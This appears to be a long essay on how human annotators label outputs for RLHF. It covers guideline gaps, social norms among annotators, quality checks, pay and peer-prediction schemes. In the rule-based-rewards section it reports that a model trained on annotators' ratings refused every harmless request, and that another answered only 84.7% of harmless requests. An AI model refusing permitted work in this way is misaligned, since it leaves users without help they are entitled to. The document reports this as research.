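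Another result suggests how the substitution works. To test workers' attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer to a different prompt. The mismatch made the answer irrelevant but no less accurate, yet workers marked it down for both relevance and factual accuracy. The researchers suspect that people first form an overall impression, which then influences how they judge each criterion.

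A guideline can partly counteract this. Overall scores reflected the errors more closely when workers had gone through the list of errors before scoring than when they had not seen the list. Naming a criterion apparently makes annotators notice it, even if the guideline doesn't specify how much it should count.

These experiments are evidence about how people judge model outputs, although workers gave scores and marked errors instead of choosing between two responses. The experiments used models from 2023, such as Llama 2, so the error rates don't describe current systems. Annotators also differ in how they treat visible features. Verbosity was the most common source of disagreement in the two preference datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined, so some annotators must have favoured the longer answer where others favoured the shorter one.

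### Personal and local knowledge

For many prompts, annotators have to supply facts or experience of their own. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (*Label from Somewhere*, 2026) asked 30 crowd workers to judge the fairness of short texts in a task modelled on RLHF, and to explain which parts of their background mattered to each judgement. Workers drew on personal experience, but they also tried to imagine how other people would see the text, and often said they were unsure. The relevant parts of their background changed from one text to the next, so recording only age, gender and nationality would have missed much of their reasoning. The study can't show how often annotators reason like this in ordinary work, because the researchers asked them to reflect, and the task took 32 minutes on average.

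In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment at OpenAI in which annotators ranked replies to requests concerning self-harm. Some favoured replies that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other regions. These annotators may have relied on local knowledge, but the paper mentions the case only briefly and does not give their number or their reasons.

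Still, careful people could easily have made that choice. Suppose one reply expresses sympathy and suggests talking to someone, and another does the same but adds the number. The second reply is better for a user in Ohio, who can use the number immediately. An annotator in the United States might recognise the number and know that it works. One in Manila might reason that an American company's users are mostly American. A third could reasonably rank the second reply lower because the user might be in Nairobi. If the prompt doesn't show where the user lives, each annotator has to guess.

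The guideline evidently lacked either an assumption about the user's location or a rule about advice that is useful only in some places. In *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), the guidelines for annotating 2,000 chatbot responses include the assumption that the user is in Northern America or Western Europe. That assumption would not fully settle the hotline case, because a US number would not help a user in Lyon.

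Mu and colleagues replaced the broad question of which reply is better with a set of propositions, or true-or-false statements about a reply. For users who express a wish to harm themselves or ask how to do it, the ideal reply apologises, acknowledges their emotional state, and gently encourages them to seek help, including professional help. It avoids judgemental language, specific solutions, and resources such as web links. The researchers graded one sample reply with an American hotline number "less good" because its resources were specific to the United States. That reply came from a model trained only to be helpful and was not taken from the annotators' rankings. Under this policy, such a number counts against a reply, whereas some annotators had counted it in a reply's favour.

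A language model grades each reply by estimating the probability that each proposition is true. During training, developers add a weighted sum of these estimates to the ordinary reward model's score:

total reward = r + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

In this formula, r is the reward model's score and each w is the weight on one φ term. Most φ terms are the probability that one proposition is true, and a few measure how well the reply fits a broader class, such as "ideal". To set the weights, Mu and colleagues generated four replies of known quality for each prompt, such as one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one reply with forbidden content. They then adjusted the weights until better replies got a higher total reward than worse ones. The only human labels they needed were their own true-or-false verdicts on 518 replies, which they used to tune the grader's instructions.

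In a test judged by researchers on the team, the resulting model avoided unsafe content in 97.3% of cases and answered 97.0% of harmless requests. A model trained on annotators' safety ratings avoided unsafe content every time but answered only 84.7% of harmless requests. The test contained no prompts that called for the gentler refusal used for self-harm, so this comparison is not evidence about the hotline problem. In a separate test, the style of these gentler refusals was poor until the researchers included more such prompts in training.

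Annotators also generated four replies to each prompt and rated them from 1 to 7. The instructions told them to make each set diverse but did not specify how many harmless prompts should include a refusal, and only a third of those prompts had a poorly rated one. Across the data, refusals with good ratings outnumbered refusals with bad ratings by three to one, and the first model trained on the ratings refused every harmless request in the evaluation. This would have happened even if every rating had been correct. The researchers had to insert bad refusals by hand and retrain before they had a usable model for the comparison.

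Even with propositions, the people who write the policy still have to judge what helps a person in distress. They make that judgement once, for all users, and Mu and colleagues leave how they should make it outside the scope of their work. Excluding resources also means that a user in Ohio no longer gets a phone number that would have worked. Mu and colleagues add that explicit rules are harder to write for more subjective tasks, such as judging an essay.

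### Guessing what the client wants

An annotator can also treat "which is better?" as "which would the client choose?", but that is hard to answer without knowing what the client wants. In a second part of their project, Ziegler and colleagues had annotators hired through Scale AI choose the best of four summaries of a news article or Reddit post. The researchers told them to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy, but did not mention copying. After training on 60,000 labels, the model mostly copied, lifting whole sentences from the source 98% of the time for news and 71% of the time for Reddit. Annotators preferred its output to summaries written by people for 84% of the news articles and 96% of the Reddit posts.

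Preferring copied sentences was sensible under a literal reading of the instructions, since such sentences are usually true to the source. Ziegler and colleagues judged 29 of 30 of the model's news summaries accurate, compared with 19 of 30 from a model trained on human-written summaries. But they did not think accuracy alone could explain why annotators preferred copying even to summaries written by people. They thought annotators had not evaluated the quality the researchers wanted, and pointed out that checking mainly for copying is quick. That would make this another case of annotators saving effort, though the researchers inferred it from the results and did not watch annotators at work.

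The researchers' own standard was also hard to guess. They picked the same Reddit summary as the annotators 46% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and admitted that they too found it hard to label consistently. The system also fed labels into training almost as soon as they arrived, so the researchers often noticed bad labelling habits only after the model had learned from them.

A year later, OpenAI changed the procedure for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), collecting labels in large batches, which left time to check them, and working much more closely with the annotators. New annotators went through paid training, where for some comparisons they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI did not keep those who were too slow or disagreed too often. Before reading the original post or comparing two summaries,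 annotators wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed.

The new instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of weight, but did not specify how to trade them off. Annotators were to learn this "through practice and feedback", which meant inferring an unwritten part of the standard from the researchers' reactions. On one set of comparisons, the annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). These figures can't be compared directly with the earlier 46%, because annotators now chose between two summaries instead of four, and chance would give 50%. Several things also changed at once, so it is unclear which helped most.

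Annotators who often agreed with the client may have come to share the researchers' view of a good summary, or they may have learned to predict it while privately preferring something else. Both would produce the same labels. Selecting annotators for agreement and penalizing them for departing from the client's answers reward both. The difference matters mainly when annotators are supposed to speak for the public, because those who predict the client's answers are not giving their own views.

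Stiennon and colleagues also gave annotators a shared chat room, where they could ask the researchers questions and discuss difficult comparisons with each other. An unsure annotator could therefore learn what other annotators thought the researchers wanted.

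## How separate guesses become a shared norm

Annotators who can talk to each other may stop guessing separately. If a project's guideline does not mention safety warnings but most annotators prefer the reply that adds one, each may have reached that choice alone, or they may be following one another. The labels would look the same either way, but a manager who wanted to change the pattern would need to know how it arose.

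### Four explanations for one pattern

The simplest explanation is habit, a regular way of acting that does not depend on what other people do. In *The Rules We Live By*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's example is brushing one's teeth, which people do whether or not they expect others to. An annotator who chooses warnings out of habit would keep choosing them even if the rest of the team ignored warnings.

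A convention depends on what other people do. In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis analysed conventions as solutions to recurring coordination problems, in which people gain by coordinating and could do so in more than one way. Suppose two annotators compare the same two replies, one of which includes a warning, and each earns a point if they agree. They do equally well if both choose the reply with the warning or both choose the one without it, and once they have settled on one, neither gains by switching alone.

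According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), Lewis held that a convention exists only if people expect each other to conform, want everyone to conform if nearly everyone does, and would want the same for some alternative if nearly everyone followed that instead. All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. By that standard, isolated crowd workers who all happen to choose warnings have no convention, even though their behaviour matches.

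For a rule to be a social norm on Bicchieri's definition, enough people must know that it exists and applies to the situation. They must also prefer to follow it if they believe that enough others follow it and expect them to do the same. Some people need no further incentive because they regard that expectation as legitimate. Others conform only if they think that someone may punish or reward them, which is realistic on a project with reviewers.

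Bicchieri reserves the term for situations where following the rule conflicts with self-interest. The warning rule would qualify if, for example, annotators earned a fixed sum per task and had to read both replies to the end to find a warning.

A precedent is an earlier decision that people treat as a reason to decide similar cases the same way. For example, a researcher may have ruled that the ibuprofen answer with a warning was better, and annotators now apply that ruling to questions about other medicines. Unlike the other three, a precedent comes from a particular case, so annotators can argue about whether a new case resembles it.

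| Explanation | Why annotators choose the warning | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | They are used to doing so | They continue after learning that most colleagues do not |
| Convention | They want to match their colleagues | They switch when colleagues switch, and nobody objects to the odd exception |
| Social norm | They think colleagues choose it and expect them to | Some stop once they learn that nobody minds, even though colleagues still choose it |
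| Precedent | Someone settled a similar case earlier | They cite the ruling, and change their labels when someone overturns it |

Each test requires changing annotators' beliefs, or at least asking about them. A norm may not appear in the labels, because people can avoid situations where it applies. Bicchieri cites a study of the Ik, hunter-gatherers who repaired leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and create a debt. Annotators who disliked the warning rule could skip prompts where it applied, if the project let them.

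Lewis argued that conventions tend to become norms, because people who see that others expect and want them to conform have a reason to conform and risk reproach if they do not. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that this shows only a tendency, since people could in principle follow a convention without ever enforcing it.

Norms can survive when most people dislike them. Bicchieri describes how people may conform in public while wrongly assuming that everyone else means it, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. If annotators privately found the warnings useless but took each other's labels as sincere, their labels could match almost perfectly even though few of them held the preference those labels expressed.

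### Convergence in the laboratory

In a dark room, a stationary point of light seems to move, and nobody can tell how far. Muzafer Sherif used this illusion in *A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception* (1935) to see how people judge when they have nothing to measure against. People who judged alone each settled into a different range. When two or three people called out their estimates together, the estimates converged, and more closely if the participants had not judged alone first. Those who began in a group kept to its range when Sherif later tested them alone.

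Nobody had told the participants to agree or penalised them for differing. An observer who had missed the group sessions would have seen their later solitary judgements as habit. So knowing how annotators behave now is not enough to tell where a pattern came from.

Jacobs and Campbell used the same illusion in *The Perpetuation of an Arbitrary Tradition through Several Generations of a Laboratory Microculture* (1961). They planted confederates who claimed that the light moved about 15 or 16 inches, when people judging alone put it at about four. After each round, a newcomer replaced one member, until all the confederates had gone. Newcomers picked up the exaggerated estimates and passed them on. Traces lasted four or five generations after the last confederate left, but the estimates gradually fell back towards the ordinary level.

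An annotation team with high turnover could in this way inherit a rule from people no current member has met. The decay suggests that an arbitrary rule weakens when newcomers' own impressions contradict it and nothing else supports it. A written answer or a scored test might make the rule last longer, though Jacobs and Campbell did not test that.

Centola and Baronchelli studied convention more directly in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions* (2015). Pairs of online players saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it, winning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. Players saw only their partner's answer and did not know how large the group was. When any two players could be paired, whole groups of 24 to 96 people settled on one name without a leader. When players were paired only with a few fixed neighbours, competing names survived in different parts of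 the network. Separate annotation teams might likewise develop different conventions under the same guideline.

In all three experiments, people learned what others had answered, but annotators working alone often do not. The results are therefore relevant only where one annotator's judgement reaches another in some way.

### Channels in annotation work

Developers mention shared chat rooms more often than any other channel. Ouyang and colleagues used one for InstructGPT, where a reply to one person could guide everyone who read it. For its earlier summarisation project, OpenAI also held office hours and occasional video calls about points of disagreement, and could show annotators cases where they had differed. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), another OpenAI paper, describes using Slack to send instructions, gather feedback and discuss tasks.

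Discussion probably makes people's judgements more alike. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. These figures are for researchers, not hired annotators, and the 95% covers only comparisons they had already discussed, so it does not show that they would agree on the next similar case.

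Annotators who share a chat room do not necessarily develop a shared standard. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic invited selected Mechanical Turk workers to a Slack channel to ensure fair pay and let them report problems. Anthropic's researchers later found that they agreed with the workers, who had largely used their own definitions of helpfulness and harmfulness, only about 63% of the time.

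Reviewers' comments spread norms more narrowly, usually between two people. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI often had a second annotator give detailed feedback on a task and let the first respond. Annotators who can respond may change the reviewer's mind, and are less likely to just learn what the reviewer wants. A reviewer who comments on many people's work can also spread a personal habit through a team.

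A written list of answers lets later annotators follow decisions made in conversations they weren't part of. For the summarisation project, OpenAI's researchers first discussed disagreements with a few annotators, then drafted instructions for the larger group. They added a list of frequently asked questions, based on what an initial group of annotators had asked. One entry evidently dealt with the accuracy score of 6. The rubric gave 7 to a summary with no errors and at most 5 to one with any unsupported statement, so 6 had no obvious use.

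The guideline reproduced in *BeaverTails* (2023), a Peking University paper about a dataset of safety judgements, contains rulings that work like precedents. In one example, an answer wrongly said that a Ukrainian election took place on January 6th, 2021. The researchers classed it as safe because the error did not involve safety, law or morality, but they classed a false assurance about eating 4,000 milligrams of salt as unsafe. An annotator who later sees a wrong date for a drug's approval has to decide which of these cases it resembles more.

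Early workers can also set the standard for those who follow. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, OpenAI first taught the task to a few trusted annotators at Scale AI. Scale then used items on which several of them agreed as benchmarks. If those first annotators shared an unnoticed preference for warnings, it could have entered the benchmarks and influenced annotators who never met them. How much experienced annotators in such workforces teach new ones directly is largely unknown, since OpenAI's researchers ran the onboarding for the summarisation project and a vendor trained the annotators for BeaverTails.

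The BeaverTails project shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of these channels. The vendor's quality team collected questions from 70 annotators and discussed them with the researchers almost daily in April and May. Over two months, the annotators' agreement with the researchers rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. The annotators may have come to share a standard, but during this period the researchers also replaced one broad judgement about harm with questions about 14 specific categories. They credit this redesign with a rise of about 15% in agreement. They had also rejected every batch during the first two weeks, which gave the vendor a strong reason to find out what they wanted.

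### How much crowd workers talk

Workers also build communication channels that clients do not provide. In *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network* (2016), Gray, Suri and colleagues combined fieldwork, interviews, surveys and platform data from four crowd platforms. They found that workers helped each other with administrative chores, shared news of well-paid tasks and reliable clients, and gave each other the social contact they would have had in an office. This undermines the common assumption that crowd workers are independent, but advice about which client pays on time does not necessarily affect how anyone labels.

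In *The Communication Network Within the Crowd* (2016), Yin, Gray and colleagues asked more than 10,000 Mechanical Turk workers which other workers they communicated with. Only about 13% had a link to another participant, and most links involved online forums. The true share was probably higher, because the study left out contacts who did not take part. Still, most workers seemed to have no such links, so similar labels from a large open crowd are weak evidence of a norm.

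Both studies predate the large RLHF workforces, where shared Slack channels could increase contact and confidentiality rules could reduce it.

### A year of direct and indirect feedback

*A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) compared two groups of annotators for IBM between May 2024 and May 2025. The annotators wrote conversations to test a chatbot that looks up passages before answering, and corrected its answers as they went, rather than choosing between replies.

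Seven internal annotators could reach the researchers by email, Slack and video call. Forty external annotators sent questions through their employer's representative, who met the researchers weekly and decided how to pass feedback on. In a pilot, both groups wrote conversations that were too easy for the chatbot, so the researchers explained to both what a harder one should look like. The table gives averages per conversation before and after that feedback.

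| Measure | External, pilot | Internal, pilot | External, main phase | Internal, main phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| Turns with a corrected answer | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Different relevant passages | 4.5 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 17.1 |

The internal and external annotators began close together and then moved apart. Part of the later gap arose because the internal annotators wrote longer conversations, but they also corrected 92% of turns, compared with 71% for the external group. Reviewers later accepted 87% of the internal conversations and 69% of the external ones, even though the outside company had already rejected 309 of 800.

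The best sign of a shared practice comes from a survey in which all seven internal annotators listed the steps of the task in the order the researchers intended. Some of the 24 external annotators who replied did not. They included three of the ten who had written more than 100 conversations, so experience alone had apparently not corrected them.

Rosenthal and colleagues attribute the differences largely to the feedback arrangements, but acknowledge that this was not a controlled experiment. The internal annotators earned an hourly wage, while the external ones were paid per accepted conversation and so had a reason to hurry. The internal group was also more experienced and did most of the reviewing, so its members may have favoured their own kind of conversation. Direct contact plausibly helped people learn what the researchers wanted, but the study did not measure whether annotators in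 either group became more like each other.

### Shared background or shared norm

Annotators might also label alike because they come from similar backgrounds or have read the same examples. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue on philosophical grounds that people's social position and experience shape how they judge a model's output. Hiring can add to this. The 70 BeaverTails annotators came from a pool of about 200, and each had to reach 90% accuracy on a test based on the researchers' answers. OpenAI used a softer cutoff of 75% agreement when it chose the InstructGPT annotators. In both cases, the annotators already agreed to some extent before they could form a norm on the project.

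For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired a second group of annotators from the same vendors without screening them, to test whether people who had supplied no training data would also like the model's answers. These annotators agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group, which had worked closely with the researchers. This suggests that screening and contact with the researchers were not the main causes of agreement. Common instructions and similar backgrounds may explain more of it, but the comparison is rough, and it is unclear whether the second group also used the chat room.

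A pattern in a dataset may not be widely shared among annotators. At one stage of Anthropic's project, about 20 workers had supplied roughly 80% of the data, so the habits of three or four prolific workers could look like a norm.

Researchers have almost never directly observed norms forming among RLHF annotators. Developers' papers mention the chat rooms but don't trace how a rule that began with someone's question came into general use. *Decoding Alignment* found that OpenAI published no further information about its annotators for GPT-4 and later work. The claim that these workforces develop their own norms is an inference from laboratory groups, other crowd work and the existence of channels through which annotators can communicate.

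An experiment could test it. A developer could assign annotators at random to separate chat rooms, give everyone the same guideline and examples, and have them all label the same unsettled cases before and after several weeks of work. The quantity of interest would be

D = agreement within rooms − agreement between rooms

Similar backgrounds and common examples raise both terms about equally, so D should start near zero. If it later rose to, say, ten percentage points, annotators must have learned something from others in their room. A D that stayed at zero would be harder to interpret, because a public forum could have spread one norm to every room. A positive D would not show whether the rooms had developed conventions, norms or precedents. To find out, the developer would have to tell some annotators that their colleagues no longer cared about warnings, and see who stopped choosing them.

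## How review, pay and colleagues enforce a norm

Norms last longer when people are penalized for departing from them. An annotator who learns that colleagues no longer care about safety warnings may keep choosing responses that include them if a reviewer still marks down those who don't. On annotation projects, the penalty can be formal, such as a lower score, unpaid work or removal, or informal, coming from colleagues in a meeting or chat channel. Most of the detailed evidence on formal enforcement comes from image labelling and content moderation, and much of the evidence on informal enforcement is workers' testimony.

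### From the entry test to removal

Enforcement starts with hiring. The InstructGPT and BeaverTails teams tested applicants against the researchers' own answers, which selects people who already share the client's standard and teaches it to some who don't. Some expert platforms screen for other things. Bianet reports that their AI interviewers judge applicants' logical thinking partly by the cadence and pacing of their speech, and that Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants. Rejected applicants with doctorates complained online that they could see no pattern in who was accepted. Unlike the tests, such interviews can hardly teach applicants how to label.

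Many projects mix in gold items, which are test questions whose answers the client or vendor fixed in advance. Annotators usually can't tell them from ordinary items, so they have to apply the tested standard to everything. Suppose that in 30% of the gold items only one reply has a warning, and the answer key always favours that reply. An annotator who always picks the warning and gets 90% of the other items right scores 93%. An equally careful colleague who thinks the warnings are useless and never picks them scores 63%. If the cutoff is 75%, the colleague loses the job, because the score doesn't distinguish disagreement about warnings from general carelessness.

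Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, describe such checks in unusual detail. Between 2019 and 2021 they studied three crowd platforms with workers in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Buenos Aires that they call Alamo. They carried out 55 interviews with workers, managers and clients, and analysed 210 instruction documents. They report that all three platforms assessed workers with the same three automatic checks, though they inferred the check based on majority answers from workers' accounts and earlier observations of Mechanical Turk.

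| Check | What the worker has to match | Who can pass it |
|---|---|---|
| Gold item | The client's answer | Anyone who shares or can predict the client's standard |
| Repeated item | The worker's own earlier answer | Anyone with a steady rule, even a bad one |
| Majority answer | The most common answer among other workers | Anyone who does what most others do |

Checking answers against the majority gives each worker a financial reason to agree with the rest, even if the client has never expressed a view. Two of the platforms showed workers their accuracy score at the top of the screen as they worked. Those who scored badly could lose access to a task or to the whole platform. A ban could also cost them money they had already earned, because the platforms paid out only after a worker had accumulated 5 to 12 dollars. All the platform workers interviewed said they were often banned from tasks.

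One worker, Juan, lost his account without explanation although his accuracy was high. He didn't ask why in the platform's official chat channel because he believed that asking questions there also led to bans. A worker in that position can't tell which answers to change, so the safest response is probably to avoid unusual answers, even correct ones.

Alamo relied more on people. Each team had a leader and several reviewers, who checked and revised the data, and a separate department measured quality. Reviewers who found an inconsistency could consult the instructions or contact the client. Workers' concerns had to pass through several layers of management and rarely reached the client.

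When a reviewer returns work, the effect on the annotator depends on the contract. IBM's external annotators earned money only for accepted conversations, so their work on rejected ones went unpaid. Alamo's workers had a regular salary, and a reviewer's correction mainly affected their scores, which managers sometimes showed to clients.

### Deferring to the client

Most enforcement happens before anyone imposes a penalty, because workers learn to anticipate what the client will accept. When Miceli and Posada asked Alamo's workers what they did if the instructions left them unsure, most said they would follow the client's interpretation. The company held "criteria alignment" meetings at the start of projects to make sure that everyone on a team thought the same way.

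On one project, the team had to invent labels for vehicles in road footage, using "neutral Spanish" without local idioms. Argentine workers and their managers had long discussions about which words the client would consider neutral. Because the client wasn't part of these discussions, any vocabulary they settled on would have been a shared guess.

Workers who defer to the client may also set aside knowledge that the client lacks. Gonzalo, a Venezuelan who labelled hate speech, found that the examples in his instructions were much simpler than the posts he had to judge. He said a Latino would read "kick the latinos out" differently from the client, who would not count it as hateful and would mark his work wrong if he disagreed. Workers who rated search results read in their instructions that the client valued their "individual opinion", but also that low-quality responses would lead to a ban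 without pay.

Workers complied for two reasons, which correspond to the two kinds of follower in Bicchieri's definition of a social norm. Some thought the client's expectations were legitimate. Alamo's workers explained that clients knew what system they were building and how they planned to sell it, so the clients' reading usually made more sense. Others feared the consequences of refusing. Olivia, who worked for one of the platforms, had no other income and paid for her own insulin to treat her diabetes.

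Miceli and Posada explain annotators' deference mainly by dependence and control, and argue that the whole arrangement is designed to produce obedient workers. The explanation from Alamo's staff suggests that some of the deference was sensible, since a client may well know better than an annotator what a label is for. We can't tell from interviews how much annotators would still defer if nobody checked their work.

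Platform workers also helped each other pass the checks. Many read little English, so members of private online groups wrote guides in Spanish that translated the instructions and explained how to avoid bans. Many groups had guides to help workers give the same answers as the majority. Because the platform penalizes workers who answer differently, the norm can hold without disapproval from the group. The researchers recruited their Venezuelan interviewees through such groups, so the study can't show how many other workers used them.

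### Pressure from colleagues

When two annotators disagree, some projects have them meet and settle on an answer. The Guardian reported in September 2025 on such meetings at one of Google's contractors, where a rater said that the more domineering of the two people "bullied the other into changing their answers". This is one worker's account, and it doesn't show how often this happened. Google's general statements about its suppliers and its use of ratings do not address how raters resolve disputes. If a project stores only the final answers, a label changed under pressure looks the same as one changed by a good argument, and the agreement rate rises in both cases.

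People who never meet can still pressure each other through a chat channel. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes how contractors police a ban on using AI for their work. Cox obtained internal documents and interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than 10,000 people. On one project, which he had described a week earlier in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, contractors rate and critique ChatGPT's replies to real users, partly to make the chatbot less sycophantic.

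One of the three contractors said people often post an example in Slack and ask "Is this AI?", and that the answer is usually yes. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, heavy use of em dashes and work finished suspiciously fast. An internal document tells reviewers not to use detection software, which it calls unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. It also tells them not to reveal why they suspect someone, because people who know the signs can hide them more easily.

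The ban is clear, but reviewers still have to decide what counts as evidence that someone broke it. Without reliable detectors, the people in the channel often cannot check their verdict, so their shared impression may become the standard. Cox does not report that annotators changed how they write to avoid suspicion, but someone who naturally works fast or likes em dashes has a reason to do so, and the change would show up in any critiques or model answers they wrote.

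Keeping the signs of cheating secret makes cheating harder, but an honest annotator under suspicion then can't learn what to correct or contest. OpenAI's early summarisation project instead explained the researchers' choices to new annotators. This suits a project that wants people to learn its standard, but it works less well for catching people who would use the explanation to evade detection.

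Two of the three contractors said that people had lost their jobs over AI use, and one called it the quickest way to get removed. One contractor admitted using AI and showed Cox what they said was their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, replied that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it removes experts as soon as it confirms a violation. It did not explain how it confirms one. OpenAI gave no detailed public reply in the report, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. Nobody has published figures on how many removals were mistaken or how much misconduct goes unnoticed. Some clearly does, since a contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox they had deliberately chosen bad responses.

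### Why paying for agreement can backfire

Gold items and reviewers cost money, so a client may want to pay annotators for agreeing with each other instead. However, two annotators will agree if they both use the same bad rule, as well as if they both identify the better reply.

Suppose two annotators compare the same pairs of replies, and each picks the better one 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 49% of pairs (0.7 × 0.7) and both are wrong on 9% (0.3 × 0.3), so they agree on 58%. If both always choose the longer reply, they agree on every pair without having to read the replies. Two annotators who are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would agree on only 82%.

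Now suppose that length is unrelated to quality and that the client pays each annotator one dollar per match. The table shows what an annotator earns on average per pair.

| The annotator's method | If the colleague judges honestly | If the colleague picks the longer reply |
|---|---|---|
| Judges honestly | $0.58 | $0.50 |
| Picks the longer reply | $0.50 | $1.00 |

Each annotator does best by using the same method as the other. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, because neither annotator gains by changing method alone. Honest judgement is an equilibrium here, but it earns only eight cents more per pair than switching to length while the colleague stays honest. Honesty stops being an equilibrium if an annotator would give up more than eight cents a pair to avoid careful reading. Picking the longer reply is also an equilibrium, and it pays almost twice as much for less work.

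Annotators can come to follow the same rule without conspiring. An annotator who notices that their labels match more often when they choose the longer reply can gradually start choosing by length. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators disagree about length, so a group wouldn't necessarily settle on that rule. Another visible feature, such as bullet points or a confident opening, would work equally well.

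### Peer prediction and its weakness

Economists and computer scientists have tried to fix the problems with paying annotators for agreement by using schemes known as peer prediction. These schemes still base an annotator's pay on how their answers compare with other people's, but adjust it so that honest, careful work is an equilibrium and, ideally, the most profitable one. Some also ask annotators to predict what others will answer and pay them for accurate predictions. Others give less credit for agreement that would be likely by chance.

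A scheme of the latter kind, which Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, include in their analysis, compares agreement on one item with the annotators' general habits on other items. For a choice between a first and a second reply, the reward is

reward = 1 if the answers match, otherwise 0, minus (F₁G₁ + F₂G₂)

F₁ is the share of other items on which one annotator chose the first reply, and F₂ is the share on which that annotator chose the second. G₁ and G₂ are the colleague's corresponding shares. The subtracted term is the rate at which the two would match if each answered at random but kept the same shares.

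This removes the reward for the simplest shortcut, always choosing the first reply. If both annotators do that, they match every time, but the subtracted term is also 1, so they earn nothing. Honest annotators who choose each position half the time match on 58% of pairs, and subtracting 0.5 leaves them 0.08 on average, so honesty now pays more.

But suppose the longer reply appears first in half the pairs and second in the other half. Annotators who always choose the longer reply then pick each position equally often, just as honest ones do. They match every time, so they score 1 minus the 0.5 penalty, which leaves 0.5, about six times the honest reward. The penalty doesn't remove their advantage because it targets answers that are the same on every item, and the position of the longer reply varies.

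Gao and colleagues show that the problem goes beyond this formula. In their main example, students mark each other's essays and can see an essay's length, formatting and grammatical errors at a glance. Earlier researchers had designed schemes in which the honest equilibrium paid everyone at least as much as any other, but assumed each person had only one piece of information about each item. Gao and colleagues assumed that people had two, an informative judgement that takes effort and a cue that everyone can see with little effort.

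They prove that no scheme can guarantee that people do best by reporting honestly if it relies only on their reports and needs no advance knowledge of how those reports should be distributed. Because such a scheme uses only the reports, it can't tell whether they come from careful judgement or from a cue that takes little effort. If the cue produces the same pattern of reports as careful judgement would, it earns the same reward for less work, so everyone is better off using it.

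The theorem shows that such situations exist for every scheme of this kind, but it doesn't establish how often real annotators would end up in one. In some experiments that Gao and colleagues cite, people reported truthfully, but in another they coordinated on uninformative answers. None involved RLHF workforces. Annotators who share a Slack channel would probably find it easier to settle on a cue than strangers on a crowd platform, though discussing the quality of the replies there could equally well support honest work.

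### Checking a sample against trusted answers

Gao and colleagues propose a simpler remedy. The client has a trusted evaluator judge a random sample of items, pays annotators on those items for matching the trusted answer, and pays a fixed amount for everything else. An annotator's best choice then no longer depends on what colleagues do. Careful work is worthwhile if

chance of a check × extra reward from care on a checked item ≥ cost of the effort

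Suppose an annotator earns a one-dollar bonus for matching a trusted answer. If the trusted evaluator is always right, careful reading raises the annotator's chance of matching from 50% to 70%, which adds 20 cents to the expected bonus on a checked item. If the effort costs the annotator the equivalent of five cents, the client has to check at least one item in four to make it worthwhile. With a larger bonus, the client could check fewer items.

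Gao and colleagues prove that, for all the schemes they examined and under fairly mild conditions, a client who adds peer prediction on the unchecked items needs at least as many checks as one who pays a fixed amount for them, even though peer prediction uses more information. If everyone else follows an easy cue, peer prediction rewards the next person for following it too, so the checks have to outweigh that reward as well as the effort of labeling carefully. Fixed pay doesn't add a reward for following the group.

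The analysis assumes that the reward costs the organiser nothing, which is true of marks or badges but not of wages. It also assumes that a trusted answer exists. A teaching assistant can usually tell whether a proof is sound, but in an unsettled case the trusted answer is some reviewer's decision. Spot checks would then enforce that decision very effectively, whether or not it is a good one. If the reviewer also favours long replies, annotators will learn to choose them.

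### Discussion without forced consensus

Discussion can bring out facts and arguments that a majority vote would miss. *Cicero* (2019) describes a system in which crowd workers argued about difficult items in real time. When the task was to identify relations stated in a text, discussion raised workers' average accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for earlier systems that showed workers more general justifications. Workers on that task had correct answers to converge on, which don't exist for unsettled cases.

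Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, designed a procedure that let workers discuss a case without having to agree. They tested it on Mechanical Turk with a task similar to *Cicero*'s and another in which workers decided whether a text was sarcastic, which is often a matter of interpretation.

Workers first labelled ten texts alone, marked their evidence and predicted whether others would agree. The system then put them into groups of three in which exactly one person dissented. They argued by text chat under invented names, in two rounds an hour apart, and each person had to explain their choice. Afterwards everyone voted again without seeing the others' new votes. They could choose either of the original labels or a third option, "irresolvable".

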